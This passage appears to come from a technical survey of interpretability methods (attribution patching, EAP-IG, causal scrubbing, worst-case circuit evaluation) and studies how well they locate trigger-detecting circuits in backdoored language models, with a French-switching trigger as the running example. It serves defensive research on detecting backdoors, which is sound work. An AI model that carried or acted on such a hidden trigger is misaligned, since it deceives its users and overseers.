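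Nanda tested the estimates on the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small and found them good for attention heads and most layer outputs, but bad for the first MLP and the residual stream. Patching the whole residual stream is a large change, and a gradient estimate is accurate only for small ones. Layer normalization makes this worse because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it, so changes along the stream's current direction contribute nothing to the estimate.

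Nanda suggests holding the rescaling factor fixed. Kramár and colleagues analyze a toy model that only rescales a vector. They calculate that fixing the factor helps when the old and new vectors are more than 60° apart and the new one is at most twice as long as the old, but often hurts when the angle is smaller. For most trigger experiments, patching the residual stream exactly is simpler and takes one run per layer and position.

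### A threshold that looks flat

A trigger detector has to ignore almost all text and respond strongly to one string, so it is likely to have a threshold. Suppose the output is

sigmoid(10(a − 0.5)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and a is 0 in the counterfactual run and 1 in the triggered run. The output rises from 0.0067 to 0.9933, so the exact effect is 0.987. But the slope at a = 0 is only 0.066, and multiplying it by the distance of 1 gives an estimate of 0.066. The curve is just as flat at a = 1, so switching to noising doesn't help. Nearly all of the rise happens between the two runs.

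Averaging the slope at several points along the way solves the problem in this case:

| Points where the slope is measured | Estimated size of the effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.066 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.066 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.991 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.980 |

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends using the midpoints of equal steps, as in the fourth row. The error shrinks inversely with the square of the number of steps for midpoints, but only inversely with the number of steps for endpoints. Endpoints do nearly as well here because the slope happens to be the same at both ends of the curve.

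Five points can fail on a sharper threshold. With sigmoid(100(a − 0.5)), the middle point falls where the slope is 25, so the estimate is 5, although the exact effect is 1. If the threshold moves to 0.6, the slope is nearly zero at all five midpoints and the estimate is 0.002. With ten midpoints, both estimates become 0.13, which is still wrong, but the size of the change shows that five points were not enough.

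*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes. In the original example, adding the ordinary second-order Taylor term at a = 0 raises the estimate from 0.066 to 0.39, still less than half the exact effect.

An output measure that flattens, such as log probability, adds to the problem. If a French word has a probability of 0.99 in the triggered run, the slope of its log probability with respect to its logit is only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so a noising estimate may miss components that the switch depends on. The logit difference avoids this flattening.

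### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to connections, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. The score of the connection from component u to a later component v is

score(u → v) = (u_new − u_run) · ∇ᵥL

where u_new and u_run are the two outputs of u, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient at the input of v. The researcher runs the model on both inputs, stores every component's output, makes one backward pass, and multiplies each output difference by the gradient at each later component. The circuit can simply be the connections with the largest absolute scores. Alternatively, the researcher can build it backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring connection that leads into the circuit so far.

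Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, added integrated gradients to make EAP-IG. Their reason was the flat-slope problem, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) also give as the weakness of plain EAP. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two inputs in m different proportions, runs the model forwards and backwards on each blend, and averages the gradients:

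score(u → v) = (u_new − u_run) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(blend k)

With the usual five blends of the original and counterfactual inputs, EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. It can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the original. EAP can't use it because the divergence and its gradient are both zero before any patch.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every connection outside the circuit carries its counterfactual value. EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's on every task. The difference was largest on two tasks, including subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 connections, largely because EAP scored the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. On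 the sentences about John and Mary, both methods leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's scores for individual connections correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and both methods' errors were much larger than the difference between those errors. EAP ranked the full set of connections more accurately, while EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so, which matter most for a small circuit. EAP-IG's scores are therefore useful for choosing candidates but shouldn't be reported as effect sizes.

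Using more blends wouldn't make the scores exact, because blending the inputs changes every component at once, while a patch changes only one. In the nine-token product from the previous section, each token would score 1/9 if its signal rose steadily along the path, although its exact effect is 0 under denoising and 1 under noising. Each token would also score 1/9 if the trigger needed only any one of the nine.

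### Inputs that no text produces

The midpoint between the embeddings of "the" and a fragment of "Nocturnus" does not correspond to any token. If the two embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, the midpoint is also 29% shorter than either. The model may process such a vector in ways that it never uses for text, and any pathway that responds only to blends contributes to the average gradient. Nanda doubts that embeddings have anything like continuous structure, since the model only receives a finite set of them. Blending also pairs embeddings position by position, so the counterfactual needs the same number of tokens as the trigger.

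The researcher can check the path with little extra compute by recording the logit difference at each blended run. If almost all of the change falls between two neighboring blends, the path needs more points there. If the logit difference goes far beyond its values at the two ends, or the model produces incoherent output, the blends are probably activating something that neither text activates.

Another version of EAP-IG blends activations instead of embeddings. If it changed only one component's output at a time, the average would converge to the exact effect of patching that component. In practice, it changes all the components of a sublayer together to reduce the number of runs, so their interactions affect the scores. Even so, it repeats the blending throughout the model, so the compute it needs grows with the number of layers. The blended activations may not occur naturally either, though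 the input text is real.

Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients of the two original inputs, without any blends. EAP-IG clearly beat this on only one of the six tasks. Blends can still matter, since the same shortcut gives 0.066 in the threshold example. The six tasks probably contain few sharp thresholds between the two runs, whereas a trigger may depend on one.

### Corrections for attention and cancellation

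Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of component that attribution patching tends to miss and corrected for each. They call the corrected method AtP\*.

The first correction is for attention. If only one token's attention score changes, its attention weight follows the same sigmoid curve as in the threshold example. A score that rises from −5 to 5 relative to the other tokens takes the weight from 0.0067 to 0.9933, with almost no slope at either end. AtP\* therefore calculates the change in attention weights exactly instead of estimating it from the gradient. To estimate the effect of patching a head's query, it combines the new query with the run's existing keys, calculates the resulting attention weights, and multiplies the change in weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. It treats keys similarly. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

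This should help find heads that attend to a trigger only when it is present. It doesn't help if the threshold is later in the network, for example in an MLP that reads the head's output. For connections into MLPs, Kramár and colleagues suggest estimating the change in each neuron's input and then applying the activation function exactly.

The second correction is for effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly raises the logit difference by 1 but also lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so the exact effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the effect through the later layer by 10%, the total becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 32-layer model, the head's score would be about 0.04, which is still too low but moves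 the head up the ranking.

In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues counted how many model runs each method needed to find and verify the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, and the corrections mostly improved it. They measured only how well the methods ranked components, not how accurately the methods estimated the size of each effect.

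Components that the gradient ranking missed can be found by actually patching random subsets of the low-scoring components, rather than estimating their effects from gradients, and comparing the runs that include a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper limit on the size of any missed effect. But the test assumes that effects roughly add up, which is doubtful for a trigger that needs several tokens together.

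### Results on benchmarks

*MIB* scores circuits by their circuit-model distance (CMD). This is the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
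| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average, but plain EAP often came close. Exact patching did much worse in Qwen, which is odd because the other methods approximate it. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many at once.

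They also tested a model trained to contain a known circuit. Exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28 for identifying the circuit's connections, which is worse than chance, while EAP had 0.73 and the two versions of EAP-IG had 0.71 and 0.81. Having too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5, so it can't be the whole explanation for a score this far below 0.5. A good CMD shows that a method chose a useful set of connections, but not that it estimated each effect accurately.

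Later methods have made modest gains. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, one team averaged the scores of several methods and lowered the CMD on multiple choice in Qwen to 0.04. Another team dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples and chose the rest more carefully. Its CMD was 0.01 on the John and Mary sentences in Qwen, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG.

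*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes a method that accounts for interactions between components. Across twelve model-task combinations from *MIB*, the method did better on a summary measure of faithfulness than ranking components by their exact individual effects. Even perfect estimates of individual effects would therefore not guarantee the best circuit.

None of *MIB*'s tasks involves a trigger. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight more models with known circuits, made by compiling short programs into transformers and then training new models to perform the same computation. Adding a program that recognizes one exact string would let researchers count how many parts of a known trigger detector each method misses.

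### How the counterfactual changes the error

When the two activations are close, the error of a gradient estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. Hanna and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG needs only a few steps because their paired inputs are so similar. In other uses, such as comparing a photograph with a black image, integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the right value. A trigger may be much further from nine common words than "key" is from "keys", and further still from random noise, so five steps may be too few for either comparison.

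Kramár and colleagues have some evidence that distance matters less than this suggests. They patched between two unrelated text fragments, one about a festival and the other about rules and regulations, and attribution patching was only somewhat less effective than with matched prompts. However, they used only one such pair, which had no trigger, and they tested the ranking of small components rather than the size of their effects.

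Moving the counterfactual closer doesn't help both directions equally. In the threshold example, suppose a partial trigger raises a in the counterfactual run from 0 to 0.2 or 0.4:

| a in the counterfactual run | Exact effect | Denoising estimate | Noising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.987 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.361 | 0.053 |
| 0.4 | 0.724 | 1.180 | 0.040 |

As the counterfactual gets closer to the triggered input, the denoising estimate detects the component once the counterfactual run reaches the steep part of the curve, but it then overestimates the effect. The noising estimate only shrinks, because its slope comes from the triggered run and stays fixed while the distance between the two runs gets shorter. A partial trigger therefore works better with denoising gradients than with noising gradients for finding a threshold.

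Noising takes less compute than denoising, because one backward pass on the triggered input can be used for every counterfactual. Testing ten fake triggers with noising takes ten more forward passes, while denoising also needs ten backward passes. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* did notably worse with denoising on the sentences about John and Mary, and they had no satisfactory explanation. A researcher with enough compute should calculate both estimates.

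Implementations can take the gradient at different points. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that *MIB*'s EAP takes it at the original input and differs from its single-step EAP-IG, although Hanna and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. The difference is small for well-matched sentences, but with a trigger it could determine whether a component appears.

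The baseline also matters. When Mueller and colleagues scored connections in GPT-2 small against average activations instead of paired counterfactuals, EAP's CMD on the John and Mary sentences rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since they evaluated every circuit with the paired counterfactuals.

### Backdoored models and exact checks

There is little direct evidence on how accurate these estimates are in backdoored models. Lasnier and colleagues computed patching effects exactly, but Antoun and colleagues used gradients to rank autoencoder features by their estimated effect on the difference between French and English logits. They multiplied each feature's gradient by its activation, which approximates the effect of setting the feature to zero and so needs no counterfactual string.

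In the last layer of the 8B model, three features were among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of the 50 test prompts. Antoun and colleagues use this layer to illustrate why attribution and intervention need separate treatment. This is likely because the gradient estimates a change in a few logits, while their interventions test whether the model continues in French. A feature can reliably raise French logits without switching the language by itself.

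*Patcher* (2026) uses gradients to find the trigger's tokens instead of the components that respond to them. Given a prompt that produced an unsafe answer, it scores each token by how strongly the answer's likelihood depends on that token, divides the tokens into two clusters, and treats the higher-scoring cluster as the trigger. This method also needs no counterfactual. But like patching one token at a time, it could miss a trigger that still works when some of its tokens are removed.

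Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the high-scoring components exactly, from the highest estimate down, which exposes any that don't matter. Important components with low estimates are harder to catch because nobody patches them. In a search for a trigger detector, the most suspicious are those whose activations differ greatly between the runs but whose gradients are close to zero. Both quantities are already available, so listing these components requires no extra runs.

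The early layers are worth patching exactly regardless of the estimates, because the GAPERON trigger's signal gathers there. Layers 0 to 7 of the 8B model contain 256 heads, so patching each head at each of the nine trigger positions takes 2,304 runs per pair of prompts, which is feasible for a few dozen pairs.

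## Causal scrubbing when the behavior is rare

Patching and gradient estimates identify candidate components, but an account of how a model detects a trigger and acts on it usually involves several components. Causal scrubbing tests such an account as a whole. The researcher works out which activations should be interchangeable if the account is right, swaps them all between inputs drawn from a dataset, and checks whether the behavior persists. Because the dataset supplies the replacements, the researcher has to choose a dataset rather than an individual counterfactual input.

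### How the test works

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from 2022 by an AI safety organization, defines a hypothesis as three things:

- a graph of the model's actual computation
- a simpler graph, the interpretation, in which each node computes some stated property of the input
- a map from each node of the interpretation to the part of the model that supposedly computes it

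Two inputs are equivalent for a node if the node has the same value on both. For example, suppose a node checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The check is true for both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, copying the corresponding activation from one run to the other should not change the model's behavior. Parts of the model outside the map are treated as unimportant, so their activations can come from any input in the dataset.

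The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each important part, it draws a random input that is equivalent to the current one, then repeats the process for the parts that feed into it. All the unimportant parts that feed into the same place take their activations from one random input. The result is usually a score:

loss recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − scrubbed loss) / (loss with shuffled labels − model's loss)

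A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the original, and 0% means it does no better than the original model's outputs paired with the wrong labels.

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Three versions of their hypothesis recovered between 72% and 88% of the loss, with the most detailed version scoring lowest. They also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. The simplest account of these heads recovered 35%, and a more elaborate one recovered 86%.

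Shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat, because a confident model has a very high loss on them. The parenthesis model's scrubbed loss was 1.22 when 72% of the loss was recovered. A model that ignored its input and always predicted the overall share of balanced sequences would have had a loss of 0.57.

### A two-node trigger hypothesis

Suppose a researcher claims that the French GAPERON trigger works through two nodes and that nothing else affects the output language. Under this hypothesis, node T, a group of early attention heads, detects whether the exact trigger is present, and node F, the last MLP, promotes French if T has detected it. Every prompt is in English and ends with either the trigger or other text in the same token positions. The measure is the logit difference between French and English.

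For a triggered prompt about tea, scrubbing goes as follows:

1. The output depends on F, whose value is "French". The algorithm draws another prompt with that value, such as a triggered prompt about football.
2. F depends on T, whose value on the football prompt is "present". The algorithm draws a third triggered prompt, about gardening, and takes the heads' activations from it.
3. Everything else that the last MLP reads comes from a random prompt, perhaps about law.
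4. Everything else that contributes to the output comes from another random prompt, perhaps about chess.

If the claim is right, the model should still favor French. If some other component also carries information about the trigger, the preference should weaken, because the prompts about law and chess probably don't contain the trigger.

### Dilution by untriggered inputs

That last step depends on how common the trigger is in the dataset, and so does the score. Consider a backdoor that makes a model print a fixed sentence, and a dataset in which one input in 10,000 contains the trigger. A researcher wrongly claims that the heads that detect the trigger are unimportant. Scrubbing gives these heads activations from random inputs, so the model stops printing the sentence and the loss on triggered inputs rises from 0.5 to 8. The average loss rises by only

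(8 − 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.00075

(Ordinary inputs that receive a triggered activation could add a similar amount.) If the model's average loss is 3 and rises to 10 with shuffled labels, the wrong hypothesis recovers 99.99% of the loss.

Adding triggered inputs helps only up to a point, because they also become replacements. If a share p of the dataset contains the trigger, a triggered input receives an untriggered activation with probability 1 − p:

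| Share of triggered inputs | Rise in loss on triggered inputs, 7.5 × (1 − p) | Contribution to the average, 7.5 × p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.5 | 0.00075 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 1.875 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every replacement contains the trigger, so the heads look unimportant again. A researcher who wants a separate score for triggered inputs therefore can't just remove the untriggered ones. The dataset needs both classes, with scores averaged separately for each, and the replacements for unimportant parts should come mainly from the opposite class.

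Evidence from ordinary tasks supports separate scores. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied the 884 mistakes that GPT-2 small made on 100,000 prompts using the sentences about John and Mary. They replaced everything outside a circuit with averages and checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model. Four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-built circuit matched 15.2% of the errors but about 98.8% of all answers, because errors are rare.

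A circuit can reproduce a behavior poorly even when the behavior isn't rare. Zhang and colleagues searched for a circuit in Gemma-2 using a set of science questions, and errors made up 38% of the examples. A circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of correct answers but only 54.4% of errors. Giving errors more weight in the search helped only partly. In one search on the John and Mary sentences, giving them half the total weight raised the match on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered it on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Errors are often close calls that a small disturbance can reverse. A trigger that moves the logit difference by several points should be easier for a circuit to reproduce, so close calls would be a less likely explanation for a low score on triggered inputs.

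Within each class, a ratio of totals is a safer score than an average of per-input ratios. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that inputs with small gaps can distort the average.

### When only one string belongs to a class

Every input in T's "present" class contains the same nine tokens. Swapping T's activation between these inputs tests whether the surrounding passage matters, but it can't test which features of the trigger matter, because those features never vary. The heads might respond to the whole phrase, to "Magnificat" alone, or to any strange Latin. If the dataset contains no other strange Latin, all three hypotheses divide the inputs the same way, so they allow the same swaps and get the same score.

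Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, and that it can't test a swap if no other input has the required property. For example, probably only one sequence in web text has a certain first name and a certain last name at particular positions. Researchers studying a known trigger can insert it into as many passages as they like, but all of those passages will contain the same trigger string.

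The dataset therefore needs near misses, such as partial triggers, and several kinds of fake triggers. Under the exact-string hypothesis, all of these belong in the untriggered class. They can be used to reject the broader hypothesis that T detects any strange Latin phrase. That hypothesis puts real and fake triggers in the same class, so scrubbing would give triggered prompts T's activations from fakes, and the model should fail to switch to French.

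Near misses can also expose a hypothesis that is too narrow. Suppose that two heads each recognize part of the trigger, and that the model writes French only if both are active:

| String | Head 1 | Head 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat | 1 | 1 | French |
| "Nocturnus" and two fake words | 1 | 0 | English |
| A fake word and "Aurorum Magnificat" | 0 | 1 | English |
| Ordinary text | 0 | 0 | English |

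If a researcher wrongly hypothesizes that each head detects the whole trigger, the hypothesis passes perfectly when the dataset contains only real triggers and ordinary text. If the dataset also includes the two partial triggers, scrubbing can take head 1's activation from one and head 2's from the other, because under the hypothesis both count as untriggered. The model then writes French on a prompt without the trigger, and the hypothesis fails.

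How often this happens depends on how common the partial triggers are. If each makes up a quarter of the untriggered class, the combination occurs in one run out of 16. If each makes up 1%, it occurs in one run out of 10,000, and dilution hides the failure again.

The correct hypothesis, that head 1 detects the first word and head 2 detects the other two, is also easier to test properly. Head 1's "present" class includes both the full trigger and "Nocturnus" followed by fake words, so the rest of the phrase varies within the class. Splitting a detector into parts generally produces classes with more than one string.

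### Activations from several contexts at once

In the two-node example, a single output combined activations from prompts about gardening, law and chess. The test of the most detailed parenthesis hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs. Such a combination may never occur in an ordinary run. A low score can therefore mean that the hypothesis is wrong or that the mixture disrupted the model, and a high score can depend on pernicious divergence.

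Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this kind of change context distortion and argue that it can make a worse circuit score higher. They compared circuits of equal size, replacing the activations outside each circuit with activations from other prompts. They scored each circuit on how closely its output distribution matched the full model's, and on how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. For circuits from four automatic methods, the circuit that matched the model's answers less often had the better distribution score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Restoring some of the model's original activations reversed the distribution-score ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

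These reversals show that the surrounding activations can determine which circuit wins. They don't show how often distortion is the cause, because Geng and colleagues chose the 100 cases from persistent failures. Their measure of the better circuit also relied on replaced activations, so it had the same weakness. The two scores can also disagree harmlessly, since a tiny change in probabilities may reverse a close decision.

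A researcher can check for the problem by running the trigger hypothesis again with all the unimportant activations taken from a single prompt. If the score rises sharply, the components depend on a relationship between their activations that was destroyed by sampling them separately. That relationship could be part of the trigger's mechanism that the hypothesis left out, or just the consistency of an ordinary passage. Keeping the passage the same and changing only the string at the end would help distinguish the two.

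### Criticisms and replies

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the main published criticism, describes tests on small artificial programs with known workings. Causal scrubbing did well on one program, which added four digits in a fixed order. The scrubbed loss was higher the more a hypothesis got the order wrong.

Causal scrubbing failed in another test because errors canceled out. The task was to say whether two bits differ, but the program always returned the first bit and was wrong half the time. The false hypothesis was that it returned the second bit. Scrubbing made some answers right and others wrong, so the average loss stayed at 0.5 and the false hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs.

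Backdoors can also cause cancellation if the labels for triggered inputs are ordinary continuations. The planted behavior then counts as an error, so leaving out the trigger detector lowers the loss and can offset increases elsewhere. Using the planted behavior as the label avoids this.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, replied that scrubbing is better understood as working out a strong prediction of a hypothesis than as a complete test of it. He also suggested searching for the allowed swaps that make the hypothesis look worst, instead of making every allowed swap at random. In the two-head example, this search would find the combination of partial triggers even if each made up only 1% of the untriggered class.

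Another reply defended averages, because comparing each input separately penalizes an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise. That is fair for small fluctuations, but a complete switch of language is too large to dismiss as noise.

The easiest way to pass causal scrubbing is to propose a hypothesis that claims very little. A hypothesis in which every activation depends on the entire input allows no real swaps and scores 100%. Even a more useful hypothesis, such as "these heads detect the trigger", may not specify the mechanism. It fits both heads that first combine the tokens into words and heads that add up all nine tokens at once, provided that both give the same result on the dataset. Redwood Research adds that a hypothesis can score too well by ignoring components that suppress a behavior.

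Causal scrubbing also makes only those swaps that should preserve the behavior. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) place it within a general theory of when a simple account of a model is faithful. Related tests also make swaps that should change the output. For a trigger, this would be a denoising patch, which copies T's activation from a triggered prompt into an ordinary one to see whether the model responds in French. When a reader suggested a similar test, someone replied that it might take the model off distribution and fail even if the hypothesis was right. Denoising is therefore a useful addition to scrubbing, but a failed patch alone doesn't refute the hypothesis.

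The authors later became less sure of the scores. In a comment on the original post, one of them wrote that they didn't know whether a score of 20% or 50% means an explanation is basically wrong or mostly right with a few omissions. The commenter proposed judging explanations by what researchers can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. For a backdoor, a good equivalent would be predicting which untested variants of the trigger will work. Shlegeris still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but thought its main contribution was the negative results that convinced the team to stop working on interpretability.

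### Searching for the worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits fail worst. The circuits choose the right name in the John and Mary sentences, complete the documentation of a Python function, and complete a later year. For each task, they ran a million combinations of an input and a replacement input, which supplied the activations outside the circuit. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, where 0 means identical. They did this with randomly paired inputs and again with the more closely matched pairs from the original studies:

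| Circuit | Random pairs, mean | Random pairs, worst | Matched pairs, mean | Matched pairs, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matched replacements greatly lowered the averages, but the worst case for John and Mary was still 15 times the mean. The year circuit gave the same top answer as the model even on its ten worst random pairs.

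The worst cases were ordinary sentences. In one, Tiffany and Sean went to a house and Sean gave someone a basketball. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the name circuit did especially badly with romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that components outside the circuit become active in those contexts. That is plausible, though the dataset had only eight objects and the worst case involved a basketball.

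The replacement input mattered as well. Five of the ten worst pairs for the name circuit used the same replacement sentence, and seven of the ten worst for the documentation circuit used the same replacement function. That function had an argument called "file", which the circuit often predicted even though it wasn't in the original input. A trigger study likewise needs to search over both passages and replacement strings, because one bad replacement string can cause most of the worst failures.

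*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that a good average can mask failures on individual inputs. High percentiles are more informative, but they may still miss a trigger. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 31,236 random samples are enough to get an upper bound on the 99.9th percentile of the divergence with 99.9% confidence. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, all the triggered inputs could lie above that percentile, and the bound would not limit their divergence. A random sample would need about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The researcher has to add triggered inputs deliberately and look for the worst cases among them.

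Newer methods try to prove limits on the worst case instead of sampling it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use software that verifies properties of neural networks. They define an input-robust circuit as one whose output stays within a chosen distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. A patching-robust circuit's output stays within that distance when activations from any input in such a region replace those outside the circuit.

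The tests used vision models, and the guarantee doesn't carry over easily to trigger strings. Small changes to the trigger's embeddings mostly produce vectors that match no token. A region of embedding space large enough to include fake triggers made of real tokens would also include a vast number of meaningless inputs.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit stays stable when a few examples are added to or removed from the dataset. This protects against accidents of sampling, but if only a few examples contain the trigger, the circuit may leave out a component that matters only for those examples.

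When a trigger hypothesis has few parts, the researcher can test every combination of near misses from a fixed list. With two heads and 50 near misses, there are 2,500 ways to choose one near miss for each head, few enough to run them all on several passages. The result holds only for those strings and passages, but the researcher can see every individual failure among them instead of only an average.

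## When two counterfactuals give two circuits

Suppose a researcher searches for the circuit behind the French trigger twice, once with fake Latin triggers as the counterfactual and once with common English words, and gets two different lists of connections. The lists may differ because the researcher is testing a different question with each counterfactual, because patching with one of them damages the model, because the search is noisy, or because the model contains several sets of connections that do the same job. More than one of these reasons can apply.

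| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Score each circuit with both counterfactuals | A circuit works with its own counterfactual but fails with the other |
| Damage | Measure how well the model predicts ordinary English after each replacement string | Predictions are much worse after one of the strings |
| Noisy search | Repeat the search with the same counterfactual and fresh prompts | The repeats differ as much as the two original circuits |
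| Interchangeable circuits | Score each circuit with both counterfactuals | Both circuits work with both |

Scoring a circuit with a counterfactual means taking the activations outside the circuit from that counterfactual. Suppose the faithfulness scores are:

| | Scored with fake triggers | Scored with common words |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found with fake triggers | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Circuit found with common words | 0.91 | 0.90 |

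One circuit works in both tests, and the other works in only one. We would expect this if the model's response to odd Latin helps produce the switch, because only a circuit scored with common words has to include that response.

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) found this kind of one-way transfer between related tasks. The models filled in a hidden amino acid in a protein segment that occurs twice. The circuit for mutated copies needed about 17% of the model's components and also worked on exact copies. The circuits for exact copies needed about 14% and didn't fully work on mutated ones.

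Changing the contrast prompts can also be harmless for one behavior and make the search fail for another. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that finds circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B by comparing target prompts with contrast prompts, then uses those circuits to steer the model. On a toxicity task, using unrelated web text as the contrast cut the overlap between the circuits' connections to 0.07, but steering still worked about as well. On a sycophancy task with multiple-choice questions, unrelated text made the search fail completely because it didn't match the targets' format.

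### Scores that depend on the test

Two circuits' scores are comparable only if both were tested the same way. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define a test, including whether to replace whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

The hand-built circuit for the sentences about John and Mary originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, but retests with other patching methods gave different scores. Replacing connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% in one version. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did replacing activations at every position instead of only those the circuit left out. The score also depended on the number of prompts in the average.

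The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 / 4.5, or 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 138%. On the real circuit, averaging percentages also gave substantially higher scores, and the scores on some single prompts were tens of thousands of percent.

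Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form its discoverers specified, so if a circuit is made of connections, the test should replace connections. Before comparing two counterfactuals for a trigger, researchers should settle all the other experimental choices and keep them the same for both.

### Noise in the search

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's importance as an average over pairs of inputs:

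importance of e = average of effect(e, x, x′) over all pairs (x, x′)

Here x is the original input and x′ the counterfactual. A search estimates this average from a sample of pairs. Switching from fake triggers to common words changes the population of pairs, so the true average can change too. Another possible test is to use four times as many prompts, which cuts the sampling error in each average by about half but doesn't change the difference between the true averages.

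In GPT-2 small, they found that even effects computed exactly varied greatly from one John and Mary sentence to the next. Gradient estimates added more error, and because a connection is included only if its score passes a cutoff, a tiny change in score can produce a different circuit. They recommend resampling the prompts many times and reporting how much the circuits overlap. Their main tests of the counterfactual itself varied the amount of Gaussian noise, so the results provide little evidence about replacement strings.

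A better estimate can reduce the noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher modify EAP-IG. Instead of multiplying the average gradient by the total change in activation, their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step between the two inputs by the change in activation during that step:

score = Σ gradientₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

If a component's activation stays at 0 for three of four steps and then jumps to 1, CEAP uses only the fourth gradient, while EAP-IG weights all four equally. CEAP's weighting could suit trigger detectors, which may change abruptly. Across samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with comparable faithfulness.

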